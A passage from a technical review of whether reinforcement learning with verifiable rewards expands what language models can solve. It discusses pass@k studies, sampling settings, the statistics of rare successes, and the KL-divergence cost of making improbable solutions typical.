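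Yue and colleagues chose problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and read the outputs themselves to check whether any of the correct answers came with correct reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

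Lucky guesses therefore do not explain most of the hard problems that the base model solved. But finding one valid solution to a problem does not show how many of the correct answers were valid. If a model answers correctly in 4% of attempts, it may reason correctly in 4% or in far fewer. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming tasks, because a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a guess. Base models also caught up with their trained versions on these tasks.

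### Prompts and sampling settings

Even with B fixed, a behaviour has no single probability, because the figure depends on the prompt and on the sampling settings. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured the effect of the settings on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. From 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, one can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on such puzzles with RLVR. They then drew 320 outputs for each of 150 new puzzles under 20 combinations of settings, five of which appear here:

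| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p | Success in one attempt | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | off | 28.4% | 37.7% |
| 1.0 | off | off | 26.7% | 43.2% |
| 1.6 | off | off | 10.7% | 44.1% |
| 2.0 | off | off | 0.9% | 29.5% |
| 2.0 | off | 0.05 | 23.8% | 46.7% |

Min-p is another way of discarding improbable tokens. At 0.05, it removes every token less than a twentieth as probable as the top one.

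The model's parameters are the same in every row, yet its success rate in one attempt ranges from 0.9% to 28.4%. At temperature 2.0, nearly all of the drop in success comes from very improbable tokens, because there are tens of thousands of them and drawing just one can ruin an output. Discarding these tokens restores most of the model's success. However, it also makes a solution impossible if the solution's first token is among those discarded, even when the model would reliably complete the rest.

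Prompts matter as much. The trained model succeeded on 28.5% of attempts with its usual prompt, but only 6.0% when it had to continue from a neutral restatement of the puzzle. Before training, fewer than 3% of its outputs were in the required format, so its success rate of 0.1% reflects formatting as well as arithmetic. Yue and colleagues gave base models no worked examples, so that base and trained models would get the same prompt. They observed that the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers as a result. Including examples might well have raised the base models' success rates.

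At the other extreme, a prompt can already contain the solution. Zhou and Li cut the model's successful outputs just after the first arithmetic operator in the final answer and let the model continue. It completed 99.9% of them, because the reasoning before the cut already contained the rest of the solution. Anyone who calls a composition latent because some prompt makes it likely has to say how much of the solution the prompt may contain.

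### Improbability in the opening choices

The main experiment of Zhou and Li asked where in a solution the improbability lies. In Countdown, a program can list every valid solution, which is impossible for most mathematics problems. They grouped the solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the first operation. The probability of solving a puzzle through a given opening is then

P(choose the opening) × P(complete the solution, given the opening)

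They followed their own training run, which used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and a public run that used the related algorithm GRPO.

In the PPO run, the single-attempt success rate rose from 0.5% at training step 25 to 28.5% at step 275, but the model's solutions became less varied. Its 320 outputs per puzzle included an average of 33.7% of all valid solutions at step 50 and 11.1% at step 275.

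The researchers had a program write 1,530 valid solutions and computed their likelihood under the model at steps 25 and 275 to see where the lost solutions had become improbable. Between those steps, the log-likelihood fell by an average of 4.50 nats per token before the first operator and 0.28 nats per token after it. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, so tokens in the opening became about 90 times less likely and later tokens about 1.3 times. Over a whole solution the fall was 11.6 nats, so the solution became about 100,000 times less likely. The model's success rate rose 57-fold over the same period, but someone who tracked only the reference solutions would have thought that the model was getting worse at the task.

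The per-token comparison somewhat overstates the role of the opening, because the opening is only a few tokens long. It accounts for 8.5 of the 11.6 nats in total, or about three quarters. It is also unclear how much of the fall concerns arithmetic. Zhou and Li attribute the largest fall to the token that picks the first number, but in their token-by-token figures it occurs three tokens before the operator, where a change in spacing or wording could contribute. Both measurements come from models already in training, so they show how reinforcement learning made some solutions rarer, not how rare solutions were in the base model.

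In a second test, which doesn't depend on likelihoods, the researchers began the model's answer with an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and let the model finish. At step 275, this raised the rate of valid solutions with the chosen opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. Some increase was certain, because the opening settles one of the choices. But picking the remaining steps at random would have succeeded only 7.0% of the time, so the model did about three times as well as chance.

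The model at step 50 completed only 11.3% of the same openings, so training had made the model better at finishing solutions it had become less likely to start. For 28 openings that it had used at step 50 but never in 320 outputs at step 275, the completion rate was 52.9%. These solutions were improbable mainly because their first few tokens were improbable, and supplying those tokens made them common.

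Other openings were much harder to complete. On a separate set of 250 puzzles, the model completed only 8.7% of 276 openings that it never produced on its own. On puzzles with four numbers, it completed 4.9% of supplied openings, compared with 1.3% for random steps. The model usually did better with its own openings than with supplied ones. In the GRPO run, supplying an opening raised solutions of the chosen kind from 10.4% to 18.8% but lowered valid solutions of any kind from 43.4% to 35.4%.

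Countdown solutions are also short, with two or three operations and six to ten tokens after the opening. In a composition of depth twenty, the unlikely choices could be spread over the whole chain, so no short hint would supply them all. Zhou and Li found some sign of this when they supplied partial solutions of different lengths. The later model's advantage over the earlier one shrank as the amount of remaining work grew.

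### When likelihood is informative

Comparing the probabilities of several outputs for the same prompt can still help to find correct ones. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved a model's answers this way without training or a checker. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each text y with a probability proportional to π(y | x)^α. With α = 4, the value they used for reasoning tasks, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

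Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a model writes AB with probability 0.4, BA with 0.3 and BB with 0.3. B begins 60% of the texts, so at a temperature of 1/4 the first letter is usually B, and AB comes up only 16% of the time. Power sampling with α = 4 sharpens the distribution over whole texts, so AB comes up 61% of the time. The same can happen in a reasoning model when a likely first step leads only to uncertain continuations.

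Exact power sampling would require the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes a draft, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on the model's probabilities for the two texts, with a correction for how likely each rewrite was. The program builds the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and makes ten rewrite attempts per block, which takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

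They compared the method with GRPO training on competition mathematics. The tests were MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (the 164 programming problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex) and GPQA (multiple-choice science questions). For the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shares of correct answers in one attempt were:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
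| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and science and did better on programming. Results for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B were similar. With a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling did much better than reinforcement learning, but that comparison is weak because training had barely improved the model's mathematics and had made its programming worse. Lowering the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random, was enough to produce more than three quarters of the gain over ordinary sampling on MATH500.

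These results support Yue and colleagues' view for problems like those in the tests. The base model already gave correct solutions enough probability for a procedure using only the model's own likelihoods to produce them. Karan and Du note, however, that the most probable text is not necessarily the best for reasoning, and accuracy on MATH500 was highest at the intermediate value α = 4.

Power sampling can only help when correct texts are individually more probable than the wrong alternatives. In the earlier example, each version of the rare proof is 2²⁰ times less probable than an ordinary wrong answer of the same length. With α = 4, that factor becomes 2⁸⁰, so a proof that ordinary sampling would find once in a million attempts would practically never appear.

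## Output never seen in sampling: zero probability, small probability and the size of the budget

If a model writes a proof once in a million attempts, a thousand samples will almost certainly not contain it, just as they would not if the model could never write it. Premise 2 of the argument for a new capability is that no feasible amount of sampling finds long chains. A run of failures can support this premise only for a stated number of attempts.

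### Exact zeros and small probabilities

A language model gives nearly every text a positive probability, so a probability of exactly zero usually comes from the sampling program, for example from a length limit. Yue and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens per output, so any longer solution had a probability of zero in their tests.

Truncation is another cause. Yue and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, as did Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) in *The Invisible Leash?*, a study of which problems models gain and lose the ability to solve in training. Suppose only two tokens are plausible at some point, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. A temperature of 0.6 changes these to 97.5% and 2.5%. Top-p sampling then keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches 95%, so it keeps only the first token and the model can never choose the second, which it would choose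 once in ten attempts at temperature 1.

These zero probabilities come from truncation in the test settings. Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 in their own training runs, so training could reward steps that the test settings would have removed. If a base model solves a problem under the test settings, it was able to produce the solution, but if it fails, it might still succeed under other settings.

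Most other unseen solutions have a positive probability that is too small to detect with the sampling budget. As Qu points out, a finite number of samples can't distinguish a very small probability from zero.

### What a run of failures shows

A model with success probability p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 128 failures, a success probability above 0.023 is hard to believe, because it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. After 8,192 failures, the corresponding value is 0.00037.

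The rule gives an upper limit on p, not an estimate. The true value could be just below the limit, a billion times smaller or zero. Exceptions are also common when there are many problems. If a model has a success probability of 0.023 on each of 500 problems, it will fail all 128 attempts on about 25 of them.

The same formula gives the number of attempts needed to see a rare success. The last column assumes a system that produces 1,000 complete outputs per second.

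| Success probability | Attempts for a 50% chance of a success | Attempts for a 95% chance | Time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 69 | 299 | 0.3 seconds |
| 10⁻³ | 693 | 2,995 | 3 seconds |
| 10⁻⁴ | 6,932 | 29,956 | 30 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 690,000 | 3 million | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻⁸ | 69 million | 300 million | 3.5 days |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.9 billion | 30 billion | 11 months |
| 10⁻¹² | 690 billion | 3 trillion | 95 years |

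Someone who draws 1,000 samples per problem is therefore very unlikely to find a solution that has a probability of 10⁻⁶, but a large laboratory could find it by drawing enough samples for that one problem. At 10⁻¹², ordinary sampling is almost hopeless for anyone.

The five-step chain of Wang and colleagues, with its success probability of 0.0024, is at the easy end of this range. At that rate, 128 attempts will most likely all fail, while 1,024 will most likely include a success. Someone who stopped at 128 might therefore wrongly conclude that the model can't solve the problem.

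### Where researchers draw the line

Practical support means the behaviours likely enough to turn up within a stated sampling budget. Researchers have made this idea precise in several ways.

Wu and colleagues count a problem as accessible to a model if a single sampled output solves it with probability above a threshold ε, under stated sampling settings. Since this probability can't be observed directly, they put a problem in the model's empirical support if at least one of n outputs passes the checker, with n between 256 and 16,384. A problem with a success probability of exactly 1/n is included about 63% of the time, so two rounds of sampling from the same model can give different empirical supports.

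Wang and colleagues use a fixed threshold of 0.023 for their null set, which contains every problem with a success probability below that value. This is the limit that the rule of three gives for 128 failures. Their feasible set starts at 0.125, or one expected success in eight attempts. They describe a correct answer to a problem in the null set as "effectively a zero-probability event", which reverses the rule of three. The rule implies that a model that fails 128 times probably has a success probability below 0.023, but it doesn't imply that every model below that limit will fail 128 times. A problem with a success probability of 0.02 is in the nullset, yet the model solves it at least once in 128 attempts 92% of the time.

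Qu uses the term "effective full-solution support" for whether complete solutions are likely enough to be found with a feasible budget, and estimates it by pass@K at the largest K the budget allows. Qu proposes no universal threshold. Researchers should choose one before training, taking into account how many samples training will draw, and check whether their conclusions change when they vary the threshold.

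One of Qu's experiments shows how easily a test can miss rare successes. A small Gemma model could perform two operations on strings of digits but solved none of 150 test problems that combined them, with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning nevertheless raised its single-attempt success rate to 48% on average. Qu then found that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems before training, again with 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of the six once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the test problems would all fail about 64% of the time. The test result of zero was therefore unsurprising, and it did not show that training had nothing to reward.

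### Coverage

A more theoretical definition compares the model with a reference that already produces good solutions. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile of a model π for a reference distribution π* as

Cov_N(π* ‖ π) = P[ π*(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N ], with y drawn from π*

This is the share of the reference's outputs that are at least N times less probable under the model than under the reference. Despite the name, a low value is good. Chen and colleagues prove that if the value is low, sampling on the order of N outputs and keeping the best one does nearly as well as the reference. With a checker that only accepts or rejects, pass@N is then nearly as high as the reference's success rate.

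The ratio cancels the improbability that comes only from the many ways to word a solution. Suppose the reference writes a correct solution in 1,000 equally likely ways, and the model gives each of them a probability of 1/100,000. Each text is then 100 times less probable under the model than under the reference. The model writes one of the 1,000 texts in 1% of its attempts, so a few hundred attempts are enough to produce one.

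Coverage can also stay good as solutions get longer. The KL divergence, used in the training penalty, is the average logarithm of the same ratio and usually grows with the length of the text. A bound based on it would suggest that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length. For models trained on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew in proportion to length, but the coverage profile did not get worse. These models learned from the same distribution that served as the reference. The theory assumes that good solutions already have a reasonable probability in the training data, so it does not show that a model will cover compositions missing from its data.

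Coverage is hard to use as a test for latent solutions because the probabilities that the reference distribution assigns are generally unknown, unless the reference is itself a language model with available probabilities. A model may also solve a problem by a method that the reference never uses, and so succeed despite covering the reference poorly. Experiments on particular problems therefore usually count successes.

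### Base models with many attempts

Yue and colleagues used such counts to argue that current RLVR does not extend what a model can solve. Their main comparison for mathematics used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The RLVR training used the training problems of GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues also tested trained models on programming and on mathematics problems with images. They drew 128 outputs per problem on some benchmarks and as many as 1,024 on others.

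The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Two other trained models with strong results on AIME 2024 began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but they also lost their lead. In one training run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

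An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each problem in 5% of its attempts, and training raises the rate on one to 90% and lowers the rate on the other to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45% on average and the base model 5%. But the trained model can never solve more than half the problems, while the base model's average passes half at 14 attempts, and at 128 it almost always solves both.

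The crossing shows that the trained model solves fewer problems than the base model at large budgets. Training could still have enabled the model to solve some new problems, with larger losses hiding those gains. Yue and colleagues therefore also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

To check that lucky guesses did not produce the result, the researchers also read solutions to eight hard problems with images, in addition to the checks on GSM8K and AIME 2024 described earlier. Both the base model and the trained model had at least one valid solution for seven of the eight. Reduced variety in the trained model's output explained only part of the result. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it did slightly better with many attempts but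 still fell behind the base model.

For most of the problems in these tests, the base model's solutions were within practical support at a budget of about a thousand samples. Yue and colleagues make the stronger claim that the base model is an upper bound on what its trained version can do. Their tests support this for the models they compared but do not establish it as a limit on reinforcement learning, and they suggest that longer training or better exploration might change the result.

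### Problems gained and problems lost

Wu and colleagues looked for gains that might not show up in an overall score. They sorted problems into four groups according to whether only the base model, only the trained model, both or neither solved them at least once. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 outputs per problem for most mathematics tests, and usually 1,024 or 2,048 for other subjects. The OLMo comparison covered only mathematics, with 256 outputs per problem.

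| Trained model | Both solved | Only the trained model solved | Only the base model solved | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

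Every trained model lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes must be luck, because one model can easily solve a problem with a low success probability when the other doesn't. But if two models had the same success probability on every problem, gains and losses would be equally common on average. Luck could explain 16 gains against 23 losses, or 83 against 104, but not 48 against 175.

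The size of the budget strongly affects what counts as a gain. Wu and colleagues tested an earlier ProRL model on puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate tasks and check answers. Each cell gives the share of problems solved by the base model and then by ProRL:

| Task | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0%, 18% | 32%, 100% | 48%, 100% | 100%, 100% (8,192) |
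| Colouring graphs with 20 vertices | 0%, 88% | 25%, 100% | 41%, 100% | 90%, 100% (4,096) |
| Boxnet (planning how to move boxes) | 2%, 10% | 19%, 29% | 25%, 37% | 35%, 49% (16,384) |
| Counting legs | 4%, 28% | 30%, 30% | 40%, 30% | 40%, 30% (1,024) |

At 128 attempts, ProRL seems to have gained the ability to solve two thirds of the dice problems, but the base model solves them all by 8,192 attempts. On graph colouring, the base model closes most of the gap by 4,096 attempts. On Boxnet, ProRL is still well ahead after 16,384 attempts, so that gain is the hardest to attribute to a small budget. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have made partly reliable subskills work together, the mechanism Wang and colleagues propose, or may have taught the model the required answer format. They had already corrected for several formatting problems, but tested neither explanation.

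When the sampling budget is very large, even rare mistakes by the checker matter. If the checker accepts an invalid solution once in 10,000 attempts, a problem has a 56% chance of counting as solved within 8,192 attempts, even if the model never solves it validly. On AIME 2024, the base model reached 93.3% at that budget and ProRL reached 83.3%. But blind guessing would almost certainly produce the right answer to any given AIME problem in that many attempts, so the base model may have guessed some of the answers that ProRL missed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checkers may accept a right answer without sound reasoning. They also cite earlier work that required both and reached a more favourable view of RLVR.

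Real losses in pass@k would still need an explanation, because none would occur under the simplest account of reinforcement learning. In that account, training only multiplies the probability of every correct output to a problem by the same factor and lowers the probability of incorrect outputs to make room. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k could then never fall. Actual training changes parameters that all problems share and learns from limited samples, so progress on one problem can reduce success on another.

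The losses often grew as training continued. On a set of olympiad problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 after 30 training steps. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Wu and colleagues did not resample the individual problems that only one model had solved. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, did this for some of them, in a study of 20 released models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Each had undergone reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. Their base models already wrote long reasoning before answering. Yang drew eight outputs per problem from each model on physics and mathematics, under fixed limits on length, and divided the change in single-attempt success into three parts:

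- Finishing is the part due to reaching an answer before the length limit more or less often.
- Reliability is the part due to being right more or less often once finished.
- Reach is the part due to problems that one model solves and the other finishes and gets wrong all eight times.

To calculate reach, let U be the problems that the base model finishes and gets wrong in all eight attempts, and U′ the problems on which the trained model does so. With n problems in total,

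reach = (1/n) × [ Σ over U of the trained model's success rate − Σ over U′ of the base model's success rate ]

Suppose that in a set of 300 problems, the trained model solves eight of those in U half the time each, and the base model solves two of those in U′ half the time each. Reach is then (4 − 1)/300, or one percentage point. Reach subtracts the second sum because either model can miss a problem eight times by bad luck.

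At tight length limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. The trained models had often learned to fit their reasoning into the space available, and the base models closed most of this gap when they were allowed to write more. At the length limits used in training, finishing added an average of 1.7 points on physics, reliability added 2.6 and reach added 0.3. Reach did not exceed 2.1 points for any model on any of the four sets of problems. Reach is a net figure, so it can be small even when a model has gained and lost many problems.

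Yang then examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. For 121 of these, more samples were available:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| The base model solved the problem in 56 more attempts | 87 |
| The difference disappeared when both models answered again | 22 |
| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| The trained model had solved physics that the base model got wrong | 3 |

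Reading the other 23 cases, without further sampling, turned up two more genuine differences. So five of the 144 held up, or 3.5%.

The failure rate is high partly because only eight attempts were used. By the exact version of the rule of three, eight failures are compatible with a success probability as high as 31%, so a problem the base model misses eight times may be only moderately difficult for it. Eight samples can identify candidates for new abilities but can't show that any of them were outside the base model's practical support at a budget of a thousand samples.

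The selection of problems also limits the result. The main physics set contained 300 problems that another base model, used in Yang's own training experiment, could solve at least sometimes. This filter removed many of the problems on which training might have added something. Yang therefore repeated the measurement on 671 physics problems without the filter, where reach was at most 1.8 points. The two models with the highest reach there, QuestA and KnowRL, were trained with partial solutions or hints. Together they had 19 clear wins over their base models on this set, and 13 of these held up when Yang read them. That share is much larger than in the main set, though the number of problems is still small.

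The definition of reach is also strict, because it excludes any problem that the base model never solved if even one of its eight outputs hit the length limit. These problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain for most models and a third for those with the tightest limits. Counting them as unsolved would raise reach above two points for only one model, ProRL v2, where it would be 6.7 points. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of the excluded problems that the trained models got right.

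Yang also asked whether the trained models' solutions contained steps that the base models lacked. A language model compared pairs of solutions and pointed out such steps, and Yang checked its claims in a random sample of 50 pairs. Yang confirmed ten of the claimed steps in the trained models' solutions, but nine of them also appeared somewhere in the base model's outputs. In this small sample, the trained models were mostly using steps already available to the base models. The study is a preprint by one researcher and relied on a language model for most of the reading.

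### The objection that the base models were already good at these tasks

Some researchers object that base models catch up only in subjects that their earlier training covered well. Mathematics and programming are prominent in that training, and a test can't reveal many new abilities if the base model already solves nearly everything. For example, ProRL's base model solved 99.6% of MATH500 within 8,192 attempts, which left only two problems unsolved.

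Figures from Wu and colleagues allow a partial check. ProRL v2 solved 9 (7%) of the 136 mathematics problems that its base model failed to solve. In the other subjects, it solved a similar share, 39 (6%) of 705, although there was much more room to improve. However, many of these 705 problems were poor tests of composition. They included hundreds of short factual questions, and practice at reasoning won't supply a fact the model never learned.

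Other training methods did improve on the base model on the same benchmarks. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, and it outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of problems in two ways. Imitating written solutions raised its pass@256 on Minerva from 63.2% to 66.9%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 55.1%. With one attempt, reinforcement learning scored higher, at 40.8% compared with 36.0%. The benchmark was therefore hard enough to show an improvement, though written solutions gave the model more information to learn from than a reward for the final answer would.

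The objection doesn't change the main finding that, on ordinary benchmarks, most of these released models' improvement came on problems the base model could already solve within a feasible number of attempts. But it does undermine the inference from this finding to a general limit on reinforcement learning, because the benchmarks contain few problems where the base model demonstrably has every primitive yet solves the whole problem with a probability far below one in 10,000. Yuan and colleagues built synthetic tasks closer to that description, and ProRL also reports gains on tasks where its base model did badly.

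## Bits of selection needed to make an improbable behaviour typical

Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and training raises this to nine attempts in ten. One way to express the size of the task is in bits of selection, where p is the behaviour's original probability:

bits of selection = log₂(1/p)

A filter that passes half of a model's outputs applies one bit of selection, and one that passes a quarter applies two. The five-step chain with a success probability of 0.3⁵ needs 8.7 bits, because only about one output in 410 is correct. When steps are independent, their bits add. Each step with a success probability of 0.3 contributes 1.74 bits, so a chain of twenty needs about 35. The number of bits therefore grows linearly with depth, even though the success probability shrinks exponentially.

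*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a general measure, in bits, of how strongly a process steers towards preferred outcomes. One ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the share at least as good as the one achieved, and takes the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. An outcome that only one in a million random outcomes would equal or beat scores about 20 bits. If the base model supplies the random outcomes and a checker accepts or rejects them, a correct output scores log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the base model produces a correct output.

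### The smallest change that makes success certain

Bits of selection also measure how far a model has to move from its starting point. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence. To calculate it, draw a text from the new policy π′, work out how many times more probable the text is under π′ than under the base model π, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over everything the new policy might write:

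KL(π′ ‖ π) = Σ π′(y | x) × log₂( π′(y | x) / π(y | x) )

It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

The simplest way to make success certain is to sample from the base model until the checker accepts an output. This conditions the model on success. Wrong texts get probability zero. The probabilities of correct texts keep the same ratios to each other but must add up to 1 instead of p, so each correct text becomes 1/p times as probable. The logarithm in the formula is then log₂(1/p) for every text the new policy can write, so the average is also log₂(1/p). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this result in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and note that the procedure takes 1/p attempts on average.

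No other policy that always succeeds is closer to the base model. Let π_B be the conditioned policy and π′ any policy that writes only correct texts. On correct texts, π equals p × π_B. Substituting this into the formula gives

KL(π′ ‖ π) = log₂(1/p) + KL(π′ ‖ π_B)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if π′ and π_B are the same.

Other policies that always succeed can be much further away. For the rare proof in the earlier example, conditioning the model on writing some correct version takes 20 bits. A model that memorised one wording and always wrote it would be just as successful, but it would be 520 bits away.

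### Reaching a lower success rate

A behaviour can be typical without being certain. To reach a success rate q with the smallest change, multiply the probability of every correct text by q/p and that of every incorrect text by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The cost is

q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For a behaviour with p = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, this gives:

| Success rate after the change | KL divergence from the base model |
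|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 bits |
| 10% | 1.5 bits |
| 50% | 9.0 bits |
| 90% | 17.5 bits |
| 99% | 19.7 bits |
| 100% | 20 bits |

Raising the success rate from 2⁻²⁰ to one half takes about 9 bits of selection, compared with 20 bits for a success rate of one. At one half, correct texts become 2¹⁹ times as probable, which counts as 19 bits, and incorrect texts become about half as probable, which counts as −1 bit. Each kind makes up half of the new policy's output, so the average is about 9 bits.

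The lower figure does not make the solution easier to find. A program that draws 512 outputs (2⁹, for nine bits) and keeps a correct one if there is one succeeds only 0.05% of the time. One way to build the policy in the table is to toss a coin for each output, sampling once on heads and sampling until success on tails. This takes more than 500,000 attempts per output on average. The KL divergence measures how much the final policy differs from the original, and building it still requires finding a one-in-a-million event.

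### Reinforcement learning as conditioning

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at a policy of the same kind. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the policy with the highest penalised reward is

π*(y | x) = π(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where β is the weight of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They read the formula as Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities in the light of evidence. The base model supplies the initial probabilities and the reward acts as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. The penalised objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the trained policy and π*, so it is highest when the two are equal.

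With a reward of 1 for correct outputs and 0 for the rest, this policy multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). To bring a one-in-a-million behaviour to even odds, β has to be about 0.07. As β shrinks toward 0, the success rate approaches 1 and the policy approaches the base model conditioned on success. Korbak and colleagues describe this limiting case using a dialogue system that must never curse. The target is the base model's distribution with every text that contains a curse removed, and the simplest way to sample from it is to sample from the base model until a text contains no curse.

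The formula describes the best policy, whether or not training can find it. A solution with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would be almost certain under π* if β were small enough, but a model that learned only from its own samples would never sample it. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and very small probabilities are a problem for the approximation. The formula also does not explain the course of training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that it does not account for an earlier finding that reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

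Without the penalty, all policies that always succeed get the same reward, including the conditioned model at 20 bits and the model that recites one proof at 520 bits. The penalty may matter less in practice. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), it often makes little difference whether training uses the penalty or simply stops once the model has moved a given distance.

### Keeping the best of n samples

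Another common procedure draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers often give its KL divergence from the base model as

log n − (n − 1)/n nats

For n = 1,024 this is 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits. It is less than log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits because only the very best outputs become 1,024 times as probable, and the selected output is usually slightly worse than those.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is only an upper limit. It is accurate if no two outputs have the same score and the n samples are unlikely to repeat a text. The second condition holds if n² times the probability of the most likely text is far below 1. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same limit by a different method that also covers models with continuous outputs, such as image generators.

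A pass/fail checker violates the first condition, because all correct outputs have the same score. Beirami and colleagues give an example with two equally likely outputs, one right and one wrong. Keeping the best of n samples makes the right output practically certain when n is large. This moves the policy at most 1 bit from the base model, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is also wrong when success is rare. With p = 2⁻²⁰ and n = 1,024, the procedure succeeds about once in a thousand cases, and the new policy is about 0.008 bits from the base model, not 8.6. For tasks with verifiable answers, the expression for a success rate q gives the correct number of bits when q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

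### Selecting all at once or in stages

The number of attempts needed to find a solution depends on whether a checker can recognise partial solutions, as well as on the number of bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure leaves out how many trials a process needs, and this omission matters a great deal for long compositions. Suppose a solution needs 40 bits of selection. If a checker can recognise only the complete solution, finding it takes about 10¹² attempts on average. If the solution consists of five 8-bit stages and a checker can recognise each correct stage, each stage takes 256 attempts on average and the whole solution takes 1,280.

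| Number of stages | Bits per stage | Attempts on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.1 trillion |
| 2 | 20 | 2.1 million |
| 4 | 10 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 8 | 1,280 |
| 10 | 4 | 160 |
| 20 | 2 | 80 |

Every row totals 40 bits. Checking every step of the five-step chain saved attempts in the same way. An attempt at a single stage is also shorter than an attempt at the whole solution.

Such savings depend on how evenly the difficulty is spread across the stages. If one stage needs 30 bits and the other four need 2.5 each, the hard stage alone takes about a billion attempts. The checks also have to show reliably whether a partial result can lead to a solution. In the "htoek" problem, a program can confirm that "htk" is the right string after the first operation. In a proof, however, a valid first step can still lead nowhere, so a checker that tests only validity may let the search continue from a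 dead end.

Some sampling methods select in stages. Beirami and colleagues discuss a version of best-of-n that chooses among continuations after each block of text rather than among complete answers. It generally achieves a similar balance of reward and KL divergence to ordinary best-of-n with a tenth as many samples at each choice. Karan and Du also build answers in blocks, because randomly rewriting whole long texts might take exponentially many attempts to settle on good ones. Training can also proceed in stages, if a model learns short compositions before it attempts long ones.

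### How much information one reward carries

An outcome reward checks only the end of the chain, and when success is rare it carries very little information. The average information in a pass/fail reward is its entropy:

p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

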